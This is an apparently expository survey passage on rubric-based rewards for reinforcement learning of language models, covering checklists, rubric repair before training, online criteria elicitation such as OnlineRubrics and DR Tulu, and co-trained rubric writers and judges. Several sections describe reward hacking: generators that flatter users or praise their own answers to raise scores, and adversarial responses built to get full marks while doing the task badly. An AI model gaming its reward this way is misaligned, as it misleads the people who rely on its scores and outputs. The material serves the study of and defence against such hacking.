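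One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is only about 150 at first, because correcting too quickly is dangerous. In training, the rubric's two essential criteria (the formula and the safe dose) have a weight of 1.0 each, the three important ones 0.7 each, the optional one 0.3 and the pitfall 0.9, for a total of 5.3. A response that recommends all 780 units with no warning could meet the criteria for using the formula and the patient's data, earning 1.7 of the 5.3 points, a score of 0.32. A doctor who found that too generous could raise the weight on the safe dose before training began.

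The published science example shows why someone should read these rubrics. The question is about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", and the rubric lists explaining their effect as important. A response that pointed out the mistake might lose those points. The reference answer is a single sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. That sentence directly supports one of the seven criteria, and the language model supplied the other six.

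Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter generator with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared explicit aggregation, a weighted sum of verdicts on each criterion, with implicit aggregation, a single rating from 1 to 10 based on the whole rubric. The two baselines used Likert ratings, also from 1 to 10, without a rubric. The judge was given only the response in one baseline, and both the response and the reference answer in the other.

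Implicit aggregation did best overall. It beat the plain Likert rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. It was only slightly better than ratings against a reference answer. Four generic criteria applied to every prompt did worse than prompt-specific rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training and also graded the HealthBench responses, so part of that gain may reflect its biases. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but depends less on that judge, since the questions have known answers.

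A second experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Likert rating | 23.9% |
| Likert rating with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric from reference answer | 35.9% |
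| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points to the plain rating, giving it a rubric written without the reference answer added 8.1, and giving it a rubric written using the reference answer added 12.0. So expert knowledge mattered about as much as the rubric format, and the experts didn't have to write the rubric themselves. The paper calls even its weakest rubric method significantly better than rating against a reference, but the difference in its table is 0.3 points.

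The finer details of rubric design mattered less. In a separate test, removing the pitfall criteria left the score at 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the model-written pitfalls were too generic, because predicting a generator's actual mistakes takes expertise.

The success of implicit aggregation slightly weakens the argument that a fixed rubric makes scoring easier to inspect. With explicit aggregation, a reviewer can see which verdict lowered a score. When the judge gives only an overall rating, the reviewer can still read the rubric but can't see how the judge weighed the criteria.

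### Checklists and code

Many user requests have no expert answer on which to base a rubric. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) derives criteria from the ways that responses fail. Four small models answer each instruction, and a 72-billion-parameter model uses their answers to write a checklist of possible failures. Each item is a yes-or-no question with a weight from 0 to 100. The researchers generated checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations.

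The large model then scores every response on every item from 0 to 100, and the method averages 25 such scores to reduce noise. When a program can test an item exactly, the model also writes that program, and the item's score becomes the average of the judge's score and the program's result, which is either 0 or 100. In one example, the instruction was to translate a greeting into Spanish, and the response was a jumble of several languages. The program accepted it, but the judge gave it zero. Without a checklist, the same judge gave full marks to both the jumble and a perfect translation.

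The researchers sampled two responses per instruction, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item, and trained a 7-billion-parameter generator on them with DPO. They repeated the procedure with two preference reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same judge but no checklist.

| Benchmark | Before | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge alone | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
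| IFEval (strict, per prompt) | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

The checklist was the only reward that didn't lower any of these scores, although its gain on IFEval was negligible. But the paper's title is too broad, since Skywork did better on both sets of general requests and much better on AlpacaEval. Checklists helped most when the user had stated requirements that a response could miss.

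Combining the code and judge rewards produced a FollowBench score of 75.3, compared with 73.6 for code alone and 73.8 for the judge alone. But when the starting model had no instruction training, removing the code reward raised the score from 51.7 to 55.3.

Better checklists also trained better generators. When the large model wrote checklists from the instructions alone, without seeing any responses, the generator's FollowBench score fell from 75.3 to 72.8. On RewardBench, checklists also generated without other models' responses were worse than Skywork at picking the preferred response, scoring 80.7 against 89.9 on the hard chat questions. Yet the generator trained on checklists written from the instructions alone beat the Skywork-trained one on FollowBench, by 72.8 to 69.5. Accuracy on prepared pairs is therefore an unreliable guide to how useful a reward is in training, and its effect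 on the generator needs a separate test.

DPO is again a mild test, since the reward never scores the generator's later outputs. Even so, in early experiments the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers added one maximum-weight criterion to every checklist, covering whether the response addresses the request directly, without irrelevant material, and in a suitable tone.

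Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, made a similar repair on a larger scale. They trained a model for creative and other open-ended work with thousands of rubrics. The rubrics came from human experts, language models or both, and the researchers tested each set before adding it to training. The model still produced some responses that scored higher because they flattered the user or praised their own quality. The researchers studied these responses, wrote criteria against such habits and added the criteria to later training. They report better writing and creativity without a loss in reasoning.

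In both projects, people discovered what the rubric was missing only after seeing a generator exploit it. A developer can keep the rubric fixed during each run and repair it between runs, but every repair requires another round of training.

### Repairing a rubric before training

Several newer methods try to find the missing criteria before any training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, begin by asking which scoring errors do the most harm. Let u be a response's rank under the reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and q(u) its true rank. With a KL penalty of weight τ, the trained generator's win rate against its starting point is

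win rate = ∫ q(u) · exp(u/τ) du / [τ(exp(1/τ) − 1)]

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The exponential gives most of the weight to responses that the reward ranks highly. With τ at 0.2, the top response counts about 12 times as much as the median one and 148 times as much as the worst. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the generator concentrates on whatever the reward ranks first. If the reward reverses the order of the best 30% of responses, the win rate ends at 70%. Reversing the worst 30% does no harm in that limit.

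So the rubric has to separate excellent responses from merely good ones. The starting generator rarely writes excellent responses, so Zhang and colleagues collect them from stronger models. They score all the responses with the current rubric and pick the top two. GPT-4.1 then looks for differences between them and adds or revises criteria to capture those differences. The process repeats with the new rubric. In one example, two excellent responses about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

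The researchers then froze each rubric and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter generator with GRPO. They measured win rates against a stronger version of the same model, with GPT-4.1 choosing the winner. HealthBench and PRBench use rubrics written by experts.

| Training reward | Medical win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 10.8 | 17.2 | 5.8 | 17.4 |
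| Initial rubric | 21.7 | 30.0 | 37.2 | 26.9 |
| Refined on one good pair | 22.4 | 29.1 | 39.1 | 26.9 |
| Refined on one excellent pair | 26.5 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 28.4 |
| Refined on four excellent pairs | 31.4 | 33.5 | 48.9 | 29.6 |
| Same, from more varied models | 34.4 | 35.1 | 49.6 | 30.2 |

Refining the rubric on excellent responses improved the generator on every measure. The win rates may overstate the benefit, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup so that a mismatch between annotator and judge wouldn't obscure the effect of refinement. The benchmark gains of 5.1 and 3.3 points over the initial rubric are smaller but more convincing.

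In longer runs, generators trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Those trained on the most refined rubrics kept improving or held steady for much longer before declining, so refinement delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it.

RRD, a method Shen and colleagues introduced in 2026, repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones and filters out redundant ones. The filtering matters because redundant criteria give extra weight to whatever they repeat. If a chest-pain rubric has separate criteria for calling an ambulance and contacting the emergency services, the same sentence earns credit twice. Yazdani and colleagues point out that longer rubrics also require more judge requests, which is partly why their statistical method selects a subset of criteria.

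In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask how to tell whether a proposed criterion improves a rubric. The direct test is to train one generator on the rubric with the criterion and another on the rubric without it, but repeating this for every criterion is impractical. They prove that, under an idealized form of training, comparing the average quality of the starting generator's responses that satisfy each rubric gives the same answer. In this idealized training, the generator comes to satisfy the whole rubric while changing as little as possible.

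The method tests each new criterion on two pairs of responses. For the first pair, it writes a response that meets the criterion, then edits it just enough to break the criterion. If the edit makes the response worse, the criterion may be useful. But deleting material often damages a response even when the criterion is unnecessary. For the second pair, the method therefore starts with the best response it can write that breaks the criterion, then edits it to comply. It accepts the criterion only if the compliant response wins in both pairs.

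In the paper's example, the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and a proposed criterion requires the response to check the options in at least two separate steps. Removing the steps from a two-step response leaves a bare answer, which looks worse. But a response written to violate the criterion can explain in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting that explanation into two steps doesn't improve it, so the method rejects the criterion.

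The method starts from an empty rubric, proposes new criteria or splits existing ones, and tests each addition in this way. Yang and colleagues report that the resulting rubrics improve the generators trained on them. The shortcut assumes that training produces real compliance, so it can't predict what happens when a generator only appears to the judge to comply.

Their preliminary experiment also weakens the argument that reading a rubric is enough to audit it. They planted a plausible but harmful criterion in benchmark rubrics and asked language models to identify the better version. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite chose correctly only 15% of the time when it read the HealthBench rubrics, but 76% of the time when it compared responses that satisfied each version. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 40% and 91%. Doctors might do better than language models at this, but the experiment suggests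 that anyone auditing a rubric should read the responses it rewards as well as its text.

The most direct way to find such responses is to try to cheat the rubric. In *Rubric Armor* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues have one language model write a response that meets every criterion but still does the task badly. The judge confirms that the response gets full marks, and a separate quality judge confirms that the defect is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewing model agrees that the valid criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. In one example, a response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the capital's name, so the repair adds a check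 on its location.

The researchers compared the rubrics on nine sets of prepared response pairs, with the same model writing the rubrics for all four methods.

| Method | Average accuracy | JudgeBench knowledge | RM-Bench chat | RM-Bench safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 70.1 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 89.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 72.1 | 72.6 | 60.0 | 80.9 |
| Chasing the Tail | 74.0 | 72.4 | 66.5 | 88.4 |
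| Rubric Armor | 77.1 | 74.0 | 68.5 | 91.6 |

In judging, splitting and filtering the criteria helped on knowledge questions but did worse than direct prompting on chat and safety. For training, Yang and colleagues report that their repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings across three generators.

An attack counts here only if it gets full marks. Under GRPO, training can still reinforce a response that exploits one criterion and fails another, as long as it scores above the others in its group. A generator also gets far more than seven attempts. Repair before training can be combined with further protection during training, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a simple safeguard against reward hacking.

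### How much depends on the judge

Even a good rubric needs a judge that applies it correctly, but a detailed rubric seems to make the choice of judge less important. Gunjal and colleagues trained generators with different judges. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4o-mini raised the generator's score from 22.0% to 25.3% when the judge gave plain ratings, but only from 26.7% to 27.9% when it used a rubric. The smaller judge with a rubric also produced a better generator than GPT-4o-mini without one. However, a 14-billion-parameter judge with a rubric did worse than the 7-billion-parameter one, so some of these differences are probably noise.

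A developer can also strengthen a judge by giving it more information. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, keep the judge frozen and show it supporting material that the generator never sees. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that stronger judges greatly reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how well a judge applies rubrics that people wrote. Their open-source software scores each criterion in a separate request and records a reason for each verdict. On university chemistry answers that people had already graded, Gemini-3-Flash agreed with the human verdicts 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. At 80.7%, if the errors were independent, it would judge all the criteria in a seven-criterion rubric correctly only about 22% of the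 time. A much smaller language model from an earlier study, fine-tuned for this grading task, reached 86.8%, so a strong general-purpose model is not always the best judge available.

They also used the software as a reward in a small reinforcement learning run. The mean rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then declined. On a validation set it rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but they had used that set to choose the best checkpoint, so the 0.795 is somewhat optimistic.

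Rao and Callison-Burch caution that such results can depend on the judge. They had two judges apply the same expert rubrics to three AI research assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave OpenAI's system a mean score of 0.620, while Gemini-3-Flash gave it 0.771. Both ranked Google's system first, but its lead over OpenAI's was statistically significant only with Claude as the judge. The judges disagreed on 21.5% of individual verdicts, and more often on criteria about critical analysis than on listing or depth. Switching judges changed the OpenAI system's score by about three times as much as training had raised the generator's, though the training run used different tasks.

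## The case for adding criteria as the generator changes

A stronger judge applies a rubric more accurately, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. Repairing a rubric before training helps only with faults that a person or model can already produce. Shan and Shao define a rubric's coverage as the range of relevant qualities it measures, and note that gaps in coverage let a generator raise its reward through whatever the rubric leaves out. For example, Huang and colleagues had to write criteria against self-praise, which appeared only during training.

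A fixed rubric also becomes less informative as the generator learns to meet it, because a criterion that every response meets has no effect on GRPO's advantages. Some criteria are almost always met from the start. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, checked 21 criteria against 720 attempts by an untrained generator. The attempts failed "protects secret values" 81.8% of the time but "uses allowed tools only" 2.8%.

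The remedy is to write new criteria during training, based on the generator's current responses. A separate language model writes them, and training never updates that model.

### OnlineRubrics

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start from a rubric that people wrote and add to it at every training step. Their method, OnlineRubrics, works as follows:

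1. Sample eight responses to a prompt from the current generator and eight from a control. The control is either the generator as it was before training or the generator from the previous step.
2. Show each pair of responses to o3-mini, along with the existing rubric. The model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria with positive whole-number weights.
3. Merge the new criteria that overlap, which leaves about eight.
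4. Have GPT-4.1-mini score the generator's responses on the original and new criteria together, then update the generator with GRPO.

The instructions for the second step tell o3-mini to look for responses that exploit loopholes in the rubric, and to base every criterion on something in one of the two responses, never on its own knowledge alone. The published algorithm empties the list of new criteria at each step, so a prompt that comes up again starts from the human rubric.

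The paper uses the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One response adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, another adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid, and both get full marks. Comparing them could produce one criterion that penalizes irrelevant detail and another that rewards stating that the test is specific.

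The second criterion would be a mistake because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so the test isn't specific to carbon dioxide. A generator trained on this criterion would learn to repeat the error. Requiring o3-mini to draw its criteria from the responses stops it from making up requirements, but doesn't make it check whether a distinctive claim is true.

### What Proposition 1 proves

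Rezaei and colleagues support their method with a bound on the harm that missing criteria can do. They suppose that the true reward U is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter. The rubric contains some of these (the explicit ones, E) and lacks others (the implicit ones, I):

U = w_E · f_E + w_I · f_I

R = w_E · f_E

Here w holds the weights, f holds the judge's verdicts as ones and zeros, and R is the reward used in training. Let g_U and g_R be the gradients, meaning the directions in which each reward pushes the generator's parameters. Proposition 1 states that

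‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) · ‖w_I‖₁

The first factor on the right measures how strongly the generator's output probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. The second is the sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria. The two rewards differ only in those criteria, and each one can change the reward by at most the absolute value of its weight. So if the missing weight is small, training on R pushes the generator in nearly the right direction.

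The bound describes the worst case. A missing criterion that every response satisfies adds its full weight to ‖w_I‖₁, even though leaving it out causes no error. The formula also leaves out two divisions, by total weight in the actual score and by the standard deviation in GRPO.

A more serious limitation is that adding a criterion is guaranteed to lower the bound only if the criterion is a true one with the correct weight. If its true weight is w but o3-mini gives it a weight of v, its contribution to the bound changes from |w| to |w − v|. For a positive w, adding it therefore helps only if v is between 0 and 2w. A spurious criterion has a true weight of zero, so adding it raises the bound by v.

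Suppose a rubric lacks a relevance criterion with a true weight of 4 and a safety criterion with a true weight of 2, so the total error in its weights is 6. Adding relevance with a weight of 5 lowers the error to 3, because relevance is now off by 1 and safety is still off by 2. Adding a spurious criterion with a weight of 4 instead raises the error from 6 to 10.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the weights can be quite inaccurate. The prompt asks for an economical way to make a chemical from glyoxal. The human rubric has 20 criteria, and its positive weights add up to 51. With the starting generator as the control, o3-mini added 13 criteria with a total weight of 43, so a language model determined nearly half of the available points. Several of the additions repeat the human rubric. For example, using glyoxal as the starting material and identifying the hazards of each step each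 have a weight of 5 in the human rubric and appear again with a weight of 4. The merging step compares new criteria only with one another, so it can't catch these repeats.

Most of the other additions reward general qualities, such as logical order or concision. When Rezaei and colleagues grouped the added criteria by theme, only 7.7% fell under holistic evaluation and preventing gaming.

### Results for OnlineRubrics

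The study trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts and, separately, on 1,864 expert problems in science and maths. The human rubrics averaged 10.4 criteria for the everyday prompts and 18.0 for the expert problems. Two simpler baselines also added criteria to the human rubrics. One added the fixed general requirements from the checklist study, and the other added criteria that o3-mini derived from single responses rather than pairs.

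In the table, the first four columns of results come from training on everyday prompts and the last three from training on expert problems. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. The figures for GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K are accuracies, and the rest are win rates.

| Training reward | Everyday prompts | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Expert problems | GPQA-Diamond | GSM8K |
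|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 79.2 |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 51.3 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 44.0 | 34.5 | 79.1 |
| Model-written rubric | 52.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 46.4 | 36.6 | 79.2 |
| Human rubric | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 36.2 | 79.9 |
| Human + general requirements | 59.1 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 36.6 | 80.1 |
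| Human + criteria from single responses | 64.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 57.1 | 33.6 | 78.3 |
| OnlineRubrics, control from before training | 67.6 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 61.0 | 37.6 | 80.0 |
| OnlineRubrics, control from previous step | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 38.1 | 80.5 |

Both versions of OnlineRubrics beat the unchanged human rubric on every measure, with the largest gain, 9.2 points, on expert problems. For the version that uses the control from the previous step, the AlpacaEval gain falls from 8.6 points to 2.4 once the benchmark adjusts for length, so longer responses probably account for much of the original gain. The gains on questions with known answers are at most 1.9 points. Rezaei and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so differences this small could be chance.

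Deriving criteria from single responses improved two judges' ratings on expert problems, raising the rubric score from 39.2 to 40.9 and the win rate from 51.8 to 57.1. But accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K fell below its level before training. OnlineRubrics reached slightly higher rubric scores, 41.4 and 41.5, without this loss of accuracy.

When the control comes from the previous training step, the two responses in a pair differ mostly because sampling is random, since one step changes the generator very little. Yet using this control gave better results than using the starting generator on five of the seven measures. Much of the method's benefit may therefore come from comparing any two responses to the same prompt, rather than from catching faults that training has introduced. A baseline that collects criteria from pairs only once, before training, would test this, but the study doesn't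 include one.

### DR Tulu

OnlineRubrics can find a difference between two responses, but it can't look up which one is right. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) gives the rubric writer access to search results. It uses this setup to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes long reports with citations.

Before reinforcement learning starts, a language model reads search results for each prompt and writes an initial rubric, which stays in use throughout training. At each training step, the generator writes eight reports per prompt. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, the searches used to produce them and the existing criteria, and can propose up to five new criteria. These can be positive, describing strengths or newly discovered facts, or negative, describing faults such as copying retrieved text word for word to get a better citation score.

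GPT-4.1-mini then scores the reports on all the criteria, and GRPO updates the generator. The system prunes its buffer, the stored list of added criteria for that prompt, only after this update. It calculates the standard deviation of each added criterion's scores across the eight reports, deletes any criterion where this is zero, and keeps the five where it is highest. It does not prune the initial rubric.

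Search made the criteria more specific. A language model with search access checked how many criteria stated a specific fact the response should contain, rather than just a topic to cover. This was true of 22% of the criteria in rubrics written without search, 56% of those in the initial search-based rubrics and 52% of those added during training. The model judged all the factual claims it could verify in the added criteria to be correct.

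In a small experiment, Shao and colleagues trained a generator repeatedly on a single request for a survey of a research field, starting with one criterion about citing the field's first paper. Some responses unexpectedly contained Python code. The rubric writer added criteria against irrelevant code, and such responses became less common than in a run with the fixed rubric. The experiment shows that adding criteria can reduce a new fault, but because the starting rubric was deliberately minimal, it doesn't show how often a good rubric would need such additions.

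The full system performed well against research tools available in 2025.

| System | ScholarQA (science) | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu before reinforcement learning | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
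| Tongyi DeepResearch (30B, open) | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

DR Tulu's narrow lead over OpenAI's system comes entirely from ScholarQA, mainly from its better citations. OpenAI's system scored higher on the other three benchmarks, although two of its scores come from samples of 100 questions.

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average score by 11.7 points, but the added criteria account for only a small part of that. In a separate 2,500-step comparison, a generator trained only on the initial rubrics scored up to 2 points lower than one also trained on added criteria. The gap widened during training, which is consistent with fixed criteria gradually becoming less useful.

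A 2-point gap is probably more than evaluation noise. When Shao and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 through the same search process twice, its scores on individual HealthBench questions changed by an average of 17.1 points. But if those changes are independent, they would shift the mean over 900 questions by only about 0.7 points. The comparison doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs, and repeating the training would be slow, since the final run alone took 70 days.

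The method doesn't depend heavily on GPT-4.1. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu was trained from, both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models.

An independent test on different tasks found that DR Tulu's method had almost no benefit over the fixed rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter generator three times with each method, on tasks that involve reading people's feelings, humour, intentions and preferences.

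| Training reward | IntentQA (intentions) | MOSEI (feelings) | UR-FUNNY (humour) | PrefEval (preferences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 55.6 | 65.0 | 64.7 | 56.5 |
| DR Tulu's method | 56.3 | 65.2 | 64.5 | 56.1 |

Several of these tasks have short answers, which leave little room for the new behaviour that added criteria are supposed to catch. Ong and colleagues were also testing their own method against these baselines. Their method compares the generator's distinct answers in pairs and writes tests for evidence that would favour one over the other. If "nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, a test might check whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words.

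Their experiment tests the effect of timing alone, which the OnlineRubrics study did not. Writing new tests as the answers changed, instead of keeping the first set, raised the score from 69.4 to 71.7 on MOSEI and from 46.6 to 77.8 on PrefEval, where answers are free-form. These results come from single runs of a method that differs from DR Tulu's, but they support the view that updating matters most when the generator's outputs can change a great deal.

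### What selection by variance keeps

DR Tulu's buffer ranks criteria by how much their scores vary within a group. For a yes-or-no criterion that a share p of the responses meets, the standard deviation is

√(p(1 − p))

The standard deviation is highest, at 0.5, when half the responses pass. If seven of eight pass, it is 0.33. Criteria that divide the group evenly therefore rank higher, regardless of their importance. If half the answers to the chest-pain question use headings and seven of eight tell the user to call an ambulance, the criterion on headings ranks above the one on calling an ambulance. In DR Tulu, the permanent initial rubric would probably cover the advice to call an ambulance. But an added criterion against a rare, dangerous new fault could be displaced by five trivial ones.

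*DRACO* raises a similar concern because it drops criteria that almost every group passes. Its untrained generator failed the criterion of using only allowed tools least often. If failures are independent, a 2.8% failure rate still produces at least one violation in about a fifth of groups of eight. When every output in a group scores the same on a criterion, that criterion can safely be ignored for that group. But if it is also removed from later groups, a generator that starts breaking the rule won't lose reward for it.

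DR Tulu's pruning has the same weakness over time. Once the generator stops making a mistake, scores on the criterion against it have zero variance and the criterion is pruned. If the mistake returns, the rubric writer has to detect it again. The system also selects criteria using one group of responses to a prompt and applies them to the next group, about 276 steps later, because training made 14.5 passes over the prompts in 4,000 steps.

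Criteria that every response fails disappear too, even though they may describe what the generator most needs to learn. *RISE-RL* (2026) ranks criteria by weight multiplied by failure rate, which puts important, universally failed criteria first. It uses the top five as guidance for the generator's next attempts rather than as a reward. Guidance may help the generator meet a criterion it has always failed, which a reward can't do without a success to reinforce. In a test on science questions, using the top five scored 3.6 points higher than using five picked at random.

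High variance can also come from the judge. If a criterion is so vague that the judge's verdicts are nearly random, about half the responses will pass and the criterion will rank near the top. *RubricCraft* (2026) checks for this by repeating and rewording the judge's task to see whether the verdicts change. It also reviews a criterion against the task before removing it, rather than relying on variance alone.

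Ranking criteria one at a time ignores how they combine. For example, one criterion might reward brevity and another detail, with half the responses in a group meeting each. Both criteria have the maximum standard deviation, but if no response meets both and the weights are equal, every response gets the same total and the generator learns nothing from either. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) found a milder version of this effect, with a within-group variance of 0.10 for the combined reward and 0.20 for the instruction-following criteria alone.

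Most importantly, a criterion with high variance separates responses, but not necessarily by quality. Ong and colleagues found that only about 30% to 36% of the variation in reward on MOSEI separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The share was similar for fixed rubrics and for DR Tulu's method, which keeps the criteria with the highest variance. On this task, selecting criteria by variance did not visibly make the reward a better measure of correctness.

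Some newer methods add a second test. *SERPO* (2026) keeps an archive of good, normal and bad responses to each prompt, and ranks a criterion partly by whether its scores put them in that order. *EvoRubric* (2026), unrelated to Ding and colleagues' similarly named method, has a frozen copy of the starting generator check that each criterion is valid, and favours sets of criteria whose scores agree with those of other sets. These tests can remove a criterion that separates responses for no good reason, but they depend on the archive being ordered correctly or on the frozen model detecting a false requirement. Agreement between sets of criteria is weaker evidence if the same model wrote them all, because they may contain the same mistakes.

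## The case for training the rubric writer and the judge

The language models that add criteria during training learn nothing from the results. If o3-mini proposes a misleading criterion early in a run, it is just as likely to propose a similar one near the end. The judge also keeps making the same mistakes while the generator's responses become harder to grade.

The argument for co-evolution is that these frozen models limit what the generator can learn. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest version of this argument. It argues that the evaluator should improve along with the generator because people can't supervise abilities beyond their own, checks need a known answer, and a fixed rubric can't adapt to the responses that emerge during training.

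Training an evaluator requires a reward for evaluating well, but prompts rarely come with a rubric known to be correct, so researchers score rubrics by their effects. They can reward a rubric writer when its rubric leads a judge to the preferred response, identifies correct answers, or distinguishes between the generator's own outputs. The choice of reward determines what ties the evaluator to human judgement.

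### Models that graded themselves

The idea predates rubric rewards. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written conversations and examples of grading. The model then wrote several responses to each prompt, scored them out of five, and trained with DPO on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.9% before DPO, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its average response more than doubled in length over those two rounds, and AlpacaEval's unadjusted win rate tends to favour long answers.

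After the initial fine-tuning, nothing trained the model's grading directly, and its grading instructions stayed the same. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Wu, Yuan and colleagues, added direct training for grading. The model compared pairs of its own judgements, picked the better one, and trained on these choices with DPO to improve its grading. Over four rounds, Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 27.9%, 32.7%, 35.5% and then 39.4%.

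These models improved on an outside benchmark, but nothing outside the models corrected them during training. If a model treats a confident tone as accuracy when it grades, it may do the same when it compares two grades. The newer methods use written criteria, and most also reward the evaluator for agreeing with something outside the model.

### Agreement with preference labels

The most direct outside signal is a preference dataset. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use one to train a rubric writer and a judge, each with 8 billion parameters. Their method, Rubric-ARM, shows the writer only the prompt. The judge then reads the resulting rubric and two responses, and picks one. Both models are trained on the same basic reward:

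R = 1 if the judge's choice matches the label, otherwise 0

The judge earns a further reward for following the required format, which includes discussing every criterion before it decides.

In one example, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. One response discusses armed conflict, and the other answers the question. The trained rubric writer made addressing thumb wars a hard rule, so the judge chose the second response, which matched the label. If the rubric had required only depth and detail, the judge might have chosen the first response, and the writer would then have received no reward.

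When the judge makes a wrong choice, it's unclear whether the rubric or the judge was at fault, and if both models train at once, each must adapt to changes in the other. Rubric-ARM therefore trains them in turn. It first freezes the rubric writer, generates one rubric per prompt and trains the judge on those rubrics. Then it freezes the judge and trains the writer. Each round uses a new part of the dataset.

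Xu and colleagues justify training the judge first by comparing how noisy the two updates are. Let p be the probability that the judge chooses correctly with a given rubric, and let u_j and u_r measure how sensitive the outputs of the judge and the writer are to their parameters. The variances are

judge, with the rubric fixed: p(1 − p) · ‖u_j‖²

writer: E[p(1 − p) · ‖u_r‖²] + Var(p · u_r)

The writer's extra term arises because different rubrics give the judge different chances of success. A better judge reduces the writer's first term. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.9, p(1 − p) falls from 0.24 to 0.09. The paper proves that the writer's updates are noisier, given an assumption about the relative sizes of u_j and u_r. That makes training the judge first plausible, but it doesn't prove that this order produces a better evaluator.

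The experiment gives the order some support. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 across ten benchmarks of response pairs, and training the writer first lowered the average to 72.4. About 70% of the drop came from one benchmark, on precise instructions, where the score fell from 41.9 to 24.4. The average of the other nine fell by only 0.8 points.

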